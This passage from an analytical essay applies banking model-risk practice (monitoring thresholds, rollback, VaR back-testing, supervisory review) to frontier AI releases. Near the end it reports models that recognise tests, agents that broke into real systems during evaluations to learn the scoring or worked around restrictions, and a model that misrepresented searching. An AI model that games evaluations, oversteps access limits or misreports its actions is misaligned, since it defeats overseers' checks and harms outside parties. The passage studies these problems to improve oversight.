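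Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic took 30 days to correct the routing. On 12 September, it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had identified the causes of the reported problems.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and symptoms varied across chips and models, which made it hard to trace complaints to a particular change.

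The problem was probably also hard to detect because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that Sonnet 4 normally fails on 10% of tasks and that a wrongly configured server doubles this to 20%. If 0.8% of requests go to such servers, the overall failure rate rises to only 10.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a tester would need about 2.2 million tasks before the change and as many after it. If the tester compared the two types of server directly, about 200 tasks on each would be enough. Developers should therefore report quality separately for each type of server.

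Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters. These changes are sensible, because an evaluation on a correctly configured test server can't reveal a fault in production.

### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the next such case, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced weeks of complaints to changes in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The model servers were working properly.

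| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Process verification would not have prevented the reduction in reasoning, because it worked as Anthropic intended. In Anthropic's tests, the reduction made results slightly worse and delays much shorter on most tasks, but users turned out to prefer better results to shorter delays.

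Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made earlier changes. The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week. Counting how much earlier reasoning reached the model at each turn would probably have revealed the bug sooner.

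Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was faulty. A developer would also need to know how often such a reviewer reports faults that do not exist.

The prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing showed no decline. Anthropic then ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company now plans to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more staff to use the exact version the public uses, which is a basic form of process verification.

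Some customers had already measured the decline. LeadDev described a widely circulated analysis, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which argued that Claude was doing less research before it changed code. Rentier Digital's blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* reports that the analysis covered 6,852 sessions and appeared on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic could track a similar measure itself, such as how often Claude reads a file before editing it, without having to judge whether the edit was good.

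### Testing an API from outside

Many customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. They cannot inspect the weights, but they can test whether the pattern of answers has changed. Suppose a customer asks a model to name a colour 200 times in March and again in April:

| Answer | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 120 | 90 |
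| Green | 50 | 65 |
| Other | 30 | 45 |

If nothing had changed, the customer would expect each answer about equally often in both months, for example 105 blues in each. The chi-squared test adds up the differences:

sum of (observed − expected)² / expected = 9.2

A value this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the system has probably changed.

Counting does not work for long answers, because nearly every one is unique. The customer can instead measure how similar the answers are to one another:

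difference = average similarity within March + average similarity within April − 2 × average similarity between the months

If the same system wrote all the answers, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, the customer randomly reassigns the answers to the two months 1,000 times and recalculates the result each time. If only ten of these shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

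*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a test of this type to compare commercial APIs for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Of the 31 APIs tested, 11 gave a different pattern of answers. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected about 77% of deliberate alterations, such as storing the weights less precisely.

Llama's published weights provided a reliable reference. For a closed model, the customer has only earlier answers, so the test can show that something has changed, but not whether the developer approved the change or whether the answers have become worse. A customer who tests every day should set a strict significance threshold, since a 5% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

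Small or local faults are harder to find. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a test of 200 requests would include fewer than two misrouted requests on average. Customers should also test the product they use, because a test through the API would have missed the 2026 faults, which affected Claude Code and related products but not the API.

### Indicators and thresholds

Monitoring can also reveal problems in a system that runs exactly as approved. Users may start asking for different things, or find weaknesses that no validator tested for. Most indicators that banks watch have a rough equivalent for frontier models.

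| Bank indicator | Frontier equivalent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mix of applicants | Change in the mix of requests | New misuse within a familiar topic |
| Overrides by loan officers | Refusals that staff reverse | Refusals that nobody appeals |
| Missed first instalments | Users who rephrase a question, undo an edit or give up | Errors that users don't notice |
| Customer complaints | User reports, by version and server type | Faults that users like, such as flattery |
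| Fraud alerts | Conversations that a classifier flags as dangerous | Harm in a form the classifier has not learned |

Credit scorers often measure a change in the mix of applicants with the population stability index:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose programming rises from 30% to 45% of a chatbot's requests, writing falls from 40% to 30%, and other requests fall from 30% to 25%. The population stability index (PSI) is then about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 deserves attention and a higher one suggests a major shift. A developer could use these thresholds to decide when its test prompts no longer resemble real use.

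Override rates are hard to interpret because people don't review a representative sample of decisions. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10,000 requests in a day, users appeal 300 of the refusals, and staff reverse 120. Staff have reversed 40% of the appealed refusals but only 1.2% of all refusals, and neither figure shows how many refusals were wrong. Staff should therefore review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. They should also review some of the requests the model answered, because it may have been wrong to answer them.

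Thresholds should allow for ordinary variation. If staff review a random sample of 1,000 refusals each day and normally judge 4% to be wrong, the standard deviation of the daily rate is about 0.6 percentage points. The developer could set an amber threshold at 5.2%, two standard deviations above normal, and a red one at 5.9%, three above. With no real change, chance would trigger the amber threshold about eight days a year and the red one about once every two years. A lasting rise to 5% could stay below both, so the developer should also track the seven-day average, with a red threshold of 4.7%.

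Such thresholds detect change, but they do not show how much harm is acceptable. For the most serious harms, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, one confirmed case should trigger a red alert.

### The limits that privacy sets

Developers could monitor their models more closely by reading more conversations, but these can include private details about users' health, work and relationships. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 account that the faults were harder to investigate because its rules restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

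Automatic flagging is less useful when the harm is rare, because most flags can be false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Among 10 million conversations, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read more than 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. A second automated check could reduce that number, but it would probably discard some dangerous conversations too.

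A developer can do much useful monitoring without reading conversations. It can count refusals, crashes, abandoned tasks and undone edits, withholding the counts for very small groups to avoid identifying anyone. It can also run its own test accounts in the live product. To judge the quality of real answers, it can ask users for permission to read their conversations, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. Some business customers do not allow the developer to store their conversations, so it may not notice faults that affect only those customers until they complain.

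### Credit Suisse and Archegos

An indicator offers protection only if people act on it. In March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, defaulted. The bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of its board, examines the loss.

Archegos used derivatives to bet on a few companies' shares, and gave Credit Suisse cash and securities, called margin, to protect the bank against losses. The bank tracked two measures of what it could lose. Potential exposure (PE) estimated, at a 95% confidence level, the loss if Archegos defaulted. Scenario exposure was the loss in a specified market fall, after deducting the margin.

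Both measures exceeded their limits long before the default. In August 2020, PE reached $528 million against a limit of $20 million. Scenario exposure had reached $828 million in July against a limit of $250 million. The business then asked to replace the usual scenario, a 30% fall in developed markets, with a milder "Bad Week" scenario in which they fell by 20%. The risk department agreed, but Archegos's exposure was still almost twice the limit.

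In early 2021, the bank raised the PE limit to $50 million and the scenario limit to $500 million. Its own guideline set a PE limit of no more than $10 million for a client with Archegos's credit rating.

Senior managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for reducing the risk. When they discussed it again in March 2021, they sought new margin terms within weeks, but Archegos kept cancelling calls about them. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of margin above the agreed minimum. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020.

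Staff had some reason to distrust PE. Credit Suisse had changed its PE model in January 2020, and faulty data caused some of the large numbers that followed. It changed the model again that December, and PE jumped once more. This time, the bank spent about a week confirming that the figures were valid under the new model. Internal auditors had also found more than 1,000 open breaches across the bank's clients in October 2020, so a breach no longer seemed exceptional.

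The later PE figures show that the model was unreliable in the other direction too.

| Date | PE for Archegos |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2021 | $721 million |
| 12 February | $517 million |
| 19 February | $72 million |
| 5 March | $0.2 million |
| 12 March | $227 million |
| 26 March | Default, with an eventual loss of about $5.5 billion |

An extra $500 million of margin on 18 February explains part of the fall. But the committee noted that PE never came close to the actual loss before the default. A 95% measure leaves out the most extreme outcomes, and the model may also have treated Chinese companies' shares as ordinary American ones because they traded in New York.

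The scenarios had a different weakness. They assumed that all shares in a market fell together. Suppose a hypothetical client owns $10 billion of a few shares and has bet $6 billion against the whole market. If everything falls by 20%, it loses $2 billion on the shares and gains $1.2 billion on the bet. If only its own shares fall, by 40%, it loses $4 billion and gains nothing on the bet.

The case is therefore strong evidence for acting on warnings, but not for trusting the models that produced them. Credit Suisse later planned to report to its executive board any PE breach above $10 million that staff had not resolved within five days. An AI developer should have similar rules for its red thresholds, and nobody whose product is over a threshold should be able to relax it. When a developer replaces a monitoring classifier, it should run the old and new ones together for a time. Otherwise,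 staff can't tell whether a sudden rise in flags comes from a change in use or from the new classifier.

### What UK supervisors told banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) discussed AI models with 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The PRA's slides, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), set out its current thinking but add no new rules.

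The PRA found that firms monitored riskier models more often, but that their policies generally contained no numerical limits. It considered current monitoring too infrequent for AI, and warned that six months between checks might be too long for a model that adjusts itself. Firms could define measurable triggers for a new validation and track small changes that add up. An AI model might deteriorate too abruptly to repair in time, so the PRA also suggested approving a fallback model beforehand and, in extreme cases, having a "kill switch".

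This advice suits frontier developers well, although six months is far too long for companies that release a new version every few weeks. The fallback is probably the most useful suggestion, because it lets the developer respond before understanding the cause.

### Responses and rollback

The developer should decide before release how it will respond to each kind of problem, starting with the least disruptive.

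| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| An indicator crosses its amber threshold | Run extra tests and review samples within a day |
| One type of server gives worse answers | Take those servers out of use |
| One feature causes harm, such as an agent that deletes files | Switch off the tool or restrict it |
| The whole version is worse | Return to the previous version |
| Serious harm continues and no safe version is available | Suspend the product |

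Returning to the previous version, or rollback, takes time. If a developer has moved all 2,000 of its servers to the new version and can switch back 100 at a time without interrupting the service, at 30 minutes per batch, rollback takes ten hours. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update. Partners that host the model can add further delay. Anthropic corrected its routing logic on 4 September 2025, but according to FAUN.dev, the fix was completed on 16 September on Google's cloud service and 18 September on Amazon's.

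Rollback also removes the good parts of an update. If a release makes the model flatter users but closes a security hole, restoring the old version reopens the hole. Developers can reduce this problem by releasing changes separately, as Anthropic did with three changes to Claude Code, so that it could reverse each one independently. They still have to test the resulting combination, because an old model may not work properly with newer tools or filters.

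Some effects of an update remain after a rollback. The new version may have saved notes about users that the old one will read, or left agents halfway through long tasks. It may also have sent emails that nobody can retract. The developer should keep a record of what each version wrote and did, so that staff can find and repair the results.

The engineer on duty should have the authority to roll back an update without asking the people who launched it. Restoring the update should require a validator's approval. If the alarm turns out to be false, users will have spent a few hours with the old model, which they found acceptable the day before. Anthropic similarly rolled back new token-picking code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution in 2025, although it could not reproduce the fault in that model.

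Developers should practise rollback regularly on a small share of traffic, and roll back early when they have doubts about an update. After three weeks, customers will have rewritten their prompts for the new version and agents will have saved work that depends on it, so a rollback will disrupt far more people than one on the second day.

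## Back-testing: comparing predictions with behaviour after release

Monitoring can show that a system's behaviour has changed. Back-testing checks whether the system behaves as its developer predicted before release, and the results help show how far to trust the developer's next prediction. Banks have had the most practice back-testing value at risk (VaR), an estimate of potential trading losses that they can check every trading day.

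### The Basel zones

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Under its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a bank compares its one-day VaR with its trading result on each of 250 trading days, roughly a year. A day when the loss exceeds VaR counts as an exception. At a confidence level of 99%, a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The actual number puts the model in one of three zones and sets a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement.

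| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (often called yellow) | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank that needs $300 million of capital in the green zone would therefore need $400 million in the red zone.

These boundaries come from the binomial formula. If each day has the same probability p of an exception, and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

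P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 1%, and the formula gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4% for zero to four exceptions. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model will have five or more exceptions, and leave the green zone, about 11% of the time.

Now suppose the model understates risk, and its VaR covers only 98% of days. With p at 2%, the probabilities of zero to four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, so the faulty model still falls in the green zone about 44% of the time.

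Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If the green zone ran up to six exceptions, a correct model would leave it 1.4% of the time, but the faulty one would stay in it 76% of the time. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark. In the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to explain its results before the supervisor acts. More data would help. With four years of results and a boundary at 16 exceptions, the two error rates would be about 5% and 15%, but few banks keep a VaR model unchanged for that long.

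The bank has to compare VaR with both its actual trading result and the result it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The comparison with more losses greater than VaR determines the zone. Suppose the previous evening's positions would have lost $12 million against a VaR of $10 million, but traders sold some of them in the morning and lost only $9 million. Only the hypothetical loss reveals the model's error, because the actual loss is below VaR.

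### Counts and clusters

A widely used test that Paul Kupiec published in 1995 compares the share of days with exceptions, q, with the promised share, p. For x exceptions in n days, it calculates

LR = 2 × ln[ (q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x)) / (p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)) ]

The ratio measures how much better the observed rate fits the results than the predicted rate does. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if the ratio is above 3.84. Over 250 days with a predicted rate of 1%, six exceptions give a ratio of 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so the test rejects the model at seven.

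Kupiec's test also rejects a model with no exceptions, for which LR is 5.0. The Basel scheme puts that model in the green zone, because supervisors worry more about too little capital than too much. The test's 5% significance level is only approximate with so few events, since a correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and is rejected in each of them.

Neither method accounts for when the exceptions occur. Suppose a model has ten exceptions in 1,000 days, exactly as predicted, but four of them fall on the day after another exception. The chance of an exception is then 40% after a day with one and 0.6% after any other day. A model that adjusted properly to market conditions would show no such difference. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares these two rates. Clusters are dangerous because a bank that can recover between ten isolated losses might not survive ten in a month.

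*Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009) reported North Carolina State University research that found regulators' tests did not detect when value-at-risk (VaR) measures failed to reflect large market swings.

### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

UBS reported 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. A correct model would have had about five over the two years. UBS had taken its most troubled US mortgage securities out of this VaR measure at the start of 2008, so that year's exceptions came mainly from other positions. The bank blamed extreme market movements and hedges that stopped moving in line with the positions they were meant to protect. It also acknowledged that its five-year data history made VaR slow to respond to volatile periods.

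VaR calculated from five years of history adjusts slowly to new conditions. Suppose trading results follow a normal distribution and their typical size suddenly doubles. Losses will then exceed the old 99% VaR on about 12% of days, or 31 days in 250. After three months, only 5% of the history comes from the new conditions, so VaR has risen by about 10% and losses still exceed it on about 10% of days.

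Other large banks had the same problem. O'Brien and Szerszen of the Federal Reserve studied five large US banks in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014). Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions. From then on, three of them had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. Over the whole period, including the calm years, four of the five had a rate statistically consistent with 1%. All five failed the test for clustering.

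UBS had recorded no exceptions between 1998 and 2007, when a correct model would have produced about 20, and this should have been a warning. Its VaR was probably too high during those years. That error can make a bank hold more capital than it needs, but it causes no trading losses that would draw attention to it. O'Brien and Szerszeń attribute some of the overstatement at the US banks to fees and similar income, which counted towards trading results but not towards VaR. In the journal version of their study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), they found that VaR was too high again after the crisis.

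A simple alternative model for each bank adjusted its estimate of volatility after each day's trading result. During the crisis it had fewer exceptions than the bank's own model and no clusters of them, although it overreacted to single large losses. A forecast based on recent data is therefore safer when conditions change, but it produces some false alarms. An AI developer should be wary of a good record from months in which its users and tools hardly changed.

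### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

To back-test an update, a developer writes down a predicted rate for each unwanted behaviour before release. It also decides in advance how to define and grade each behaviour, when to sample conversations, and how many to include. After release, it takes a random sample of real conversations and counts the cases of each behaviour.

Suppose the developer predicts that a new version will falsely claim to have run a program in 1 conversation out of 10,000. A sample of a million conversations should contain about 100 cases, with a standard deviation of

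√(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 10

If the prediction was 100 and graders find 130, the count is three standard deviations above the prediction. Chance would produce a count this high only about 0.2% of the time, so the prediction was almost certainly too low. A year of VaR back-testing, with only 250 results, could not give such clear evidence of a 30% error.

The developer could also use the Basel zone boundaries. The amber zone begins at the lowest count for which a correct model would produce that many cases or fewer at least 95% of the time. The red zone uses 99.99%. If 100 cases were expected, amber would begin at about 117 and red at about 139. The 130 cases would fall in the amber zone, and the developer would have to explain them to its validators.

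Two checks are necessary before anyone blames the model. The first is of the grader, which is usually another language model. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 20,000 harmless conversations, it adds about 50 false cases per million. If the true number of cases then doubles from 50 to 100 per million, the count rises only from 100 to 150. The developer therefore needs people to check the grader here too.

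The second check is for clusters. If 40 of the 130 cases came from one customer's new application, the other 90 would be close to the prediction. The standard deviation of 10 would also be too small, because it is calculated as if the cases were independent. A developer should look at the counts by day, customer, language and product before drawing a conclusion from the total.

### Replaying real conversations

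In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this kind of forecasting on ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The model awaiting release then wrote the reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

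Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, show the range of accuracy.

| Behaviour and new model | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 | 35.2 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 37.8 | 88.7 |

The forecast for hate was too low, but OpenAI would still have known from it to expect a large increase. The forecast for sexual content predicted a fall, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

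OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that half of all the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as the four examples above, the figure was 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before.

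The forecasts did less well against a simple baseline that assumes each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than this "no change" forecast, which is hard to beat when rates hardly move, as was the case for many behaviours. Replaying conversations was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. This result is respectable because a validator mainly needs warning of large changes. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so it should publish the "no change" forecast next to its own and track the accuracy of both.

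The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. Because the model and the kind of users were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the change in what users asked would have put the forecast off by a factor of no more than about 2.5. Like the Basel rule on hypothetical trading results, this comparison holds one source of change fixed in order to test another.

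The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this. They also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts during that time. The most recent conversations may therefore give the best forecasts, for much the same reason that recent market data improved VaR.

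A bank validator would check when each forecast was registered. The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The second set is fair evidence about the method, but OpenAI could not have used it to decide on the release. The team also corrected two errors after seeing the results, and one correction made its method look worse against the "no change" forecast.

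Replaying a chat is much easier than replaying the work of an agent, which may read files, change them and call other services hundreds of times. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. In a first version, a model that had to pick the real record out of a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, so it is not yet known whether the method works as well for customers' agents.

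Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Allowing for the size of past errors

In the earlier example, the developer predicted 100 cases and found 130. That difference is far larger than chance would explain, but a forecast off by a factor of 1.3 would be more accurate than half of OpenAI's. With a million conversations, almost any forecast will fail a strict statistical test, so the developer also needs to know whether the error was large enough to have changed the decision to release.

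Under the Basel multiplier, a bank whose forecasts have been poor must hold more capital until they improve. A developer could likewise multiply each forecast by a safety factor based on its own record. Suppose it accepts at most 50 cases of some behaviour per 100,000 replies and forecasts 20. If actual rates have been up to twice its past forecasts, it should plan for 40, and the update passes. If they have been up to three times its forecasts, it should plan for 60, and the update needs a fix or a compensating control before release. The developer should calculate the factor separately for each kind of behaviour, since a factor based on calculator hacking would be far too strict for most other behaviours.

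The developer can update these factors much faster than a bank, which needs a year to collect its 250 days of data. OpenAI's measurement for GPT-5.4 ran from 7 to 21 days after release, so a company with a four-week release cycle could usually finish back-testing one version before it approved the next.

### Harms too rare to count

Back-testing works only for behaviours that occur often enough for validators to count them. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all 3,000 of a set of independent tests is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.001. After 3,000 tests with no failures, a validator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, when there are no failures, this upper bound is close to 3 divided by the number of tests.

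| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes even more data than counting a known one. The researchers searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds and found none. Assuming they would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour just below that limit would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

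A developer can reduce the number of tests needed by testing where the harm is most likely. Suppose help with a dangerous pathogen can arise only in conversations about microbiology, which make up 0.1% of the total. If the model passes 30,000 tests drawn at random from those conversations, its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 there and below 1 in 10 million across all conversations. This is the bound in the last row of the table, reached with a thousandth of the tests. But it depends on the assumption that the harm can't arise elsewhere, for example in a request that presents the pathogen as part of a novel. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of weighted sampling for future versions of their method, and warn that it would still miss dangers that arise only from a model's new abilities or tools.

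For some harms, back-testing would come too late even if its estimates were perfect. A bank holds capital to absorb the loss from a VaR exception, but no reserve can make up for an epidemic, so a developer can't wait for a first case to learn that its forecast was wrong. It has to rely on safeguards, limits on what the system can do, and tests in which experts try hard to cause a failure. After its experience in 2008, UBS also shifted weight from statistical models such as VaR to stress tests.

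Back-testing can still help with these harms if the developer counts near misses, such as dangerous answers that a filter blocked. If the developer predicted 40 blocked answers per million conversations and finds 90, the model is more dangerous than expected, even if none of the answers reached a user. A fall in the count could mean either that the model has improved or that the filter has started missing dangerous answers.

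### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A VaR model does because it is a formula, but a frontier model may react to the test. The people who use a VaR model may also behave differently in the two settings. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016) found that banks under-reported their trading risk when their equity capital was low, and then had more exceptions in the following quarter.

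Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave a fresh copy of the model complete records of its work, with no other context, and asked it whether each one came from a test.

| Source of the records | Share classed as tests |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests, including coding, mathematics and alignment | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
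| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% |

The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a typical test name. The result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. It explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, and in about 0.02% of real conversations. In the same tests, 62% to 76% of the reasoning dealt in some way with how others would check or grade the work, compared with 0.12% in real use. These measures would miss cases where the model recognised a test without saying so in its reasoning.

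Recognising tests matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, but then the error in the measured rate can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.5% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in about 0.5% of tests. If it mistakes 5.4% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in about 4.8% of real tasks, nearly nine times the measured rate. A larger test would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely. Statistical bounds such as the 1 in 1,000 above would be wrong for the same reason.

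Replaying conversations reduces this problem, which may be the best reason to use the method. However, the 5.1% figure comes from GPT-5.2 continuing conversations it had begun itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older one began, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. A developer should measure recognition under those conditions too, and do so again for every new model.

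Incidents in 2026 showed that agents can also react to tests in ways that affect the outside world. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported on agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In September, Anthropic described cases in which its own models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence to the contrary. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, mostly by models that worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

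An agent that finds out how a test is scored can aim for the score, so the result no longer predicts its behaviour in use. The Anthropic cases from September show the opposite problem, a model treating a real environment as a test. An agent in ordinary use could likewise delete a customer's records because they looked like sample data. A developer that worries only about models behaving too well in tests would overlook this problem.

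Developers should therefore keep scoring code and answer keys where no agent under test can reach them, and count any attempt to find them as a failure, whatever the agent's score on the task. They should also check that a test environment has no route to outside systems, because a model that has been told it is in a simulation may still be able to reach real ones. After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like real use, so models can probably recognise them more easily, unless developers can imitate the missing websites as convincingly as OpenAI's researchers imitated coding tools.

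## Outside review by supervisors, auditors and customers

A developer does most of the checks described so far on its own models, and it has reasons to interpret the results favourably. Banks have the same problem, so internal auditors and government supervisors provide further review beyond that of the bank's validators. The auditors work for the bank but are independent of both its modellers and its validators.

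### What auditors and supervisors add

Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. They generally do not repeat the validation. Under the more specific 2011 guidance, auditors were expected to check that the model inventory was complete, validations happened on time, and validators had the standing to object.

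An auditor at an AI developer could pick 20 of the year's updates at random and ask who classified each change, which tests ran, and whether the team met the conditions for release. If one update in ten had skipped a required step, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one such update. Most of this requires no knowledge of neural networks. But auditors can only report what they find, and neither UBS nor Credit Suisse did enough about its auditors' warnings.

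Supervisors can read a bank's confidential files, question its staff and impose penalties. They also decide whether the bank may use its own models to set its capital. This approval power probably helps validators most. EU supervisors see the independent review before they approve a material change, so an unresolved objection could delay a capital saving worth hundreds of millions of euros, which gives managers a financial reason to deal with it. Penalties come later and may be small compared with the original loss. JPMorgan's $920 million in penalties was about 15% of its credit portfolio's loss. US validators lost some supervisory support in 2026, because non-compliance with SR 26-2 alone no longer brings supervisory criticism.

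### Whether supervisors catch biased models

From 2007, German banks could apply to use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate the capital they had to hold against loans. Supervisors examined the models portfolio by portfolio, and a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in its data, 45 adopted the model-based approach.

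The gradual approvals made a comparison possible. Suppose a firm borrows from two of these banks. At one, the loan belongs to a portfolio with an approved model, so a lower default estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold. At the other, the portfolio is still waiting for approval, and the estimate has no effect on capital. Both banks are estimating the chance that the same firm will default within a year, so their estimates should be similar, but the ones that affected capital were 22–29% lower.

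The approved models also underestimated defaults. Their average estimated default rate was 1.8%, while the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% each year. The underestimate was greatest for the firms that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

| Estimated probability of default | Actual rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, using estimates | Using actual defaults |
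|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital the banks needed for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

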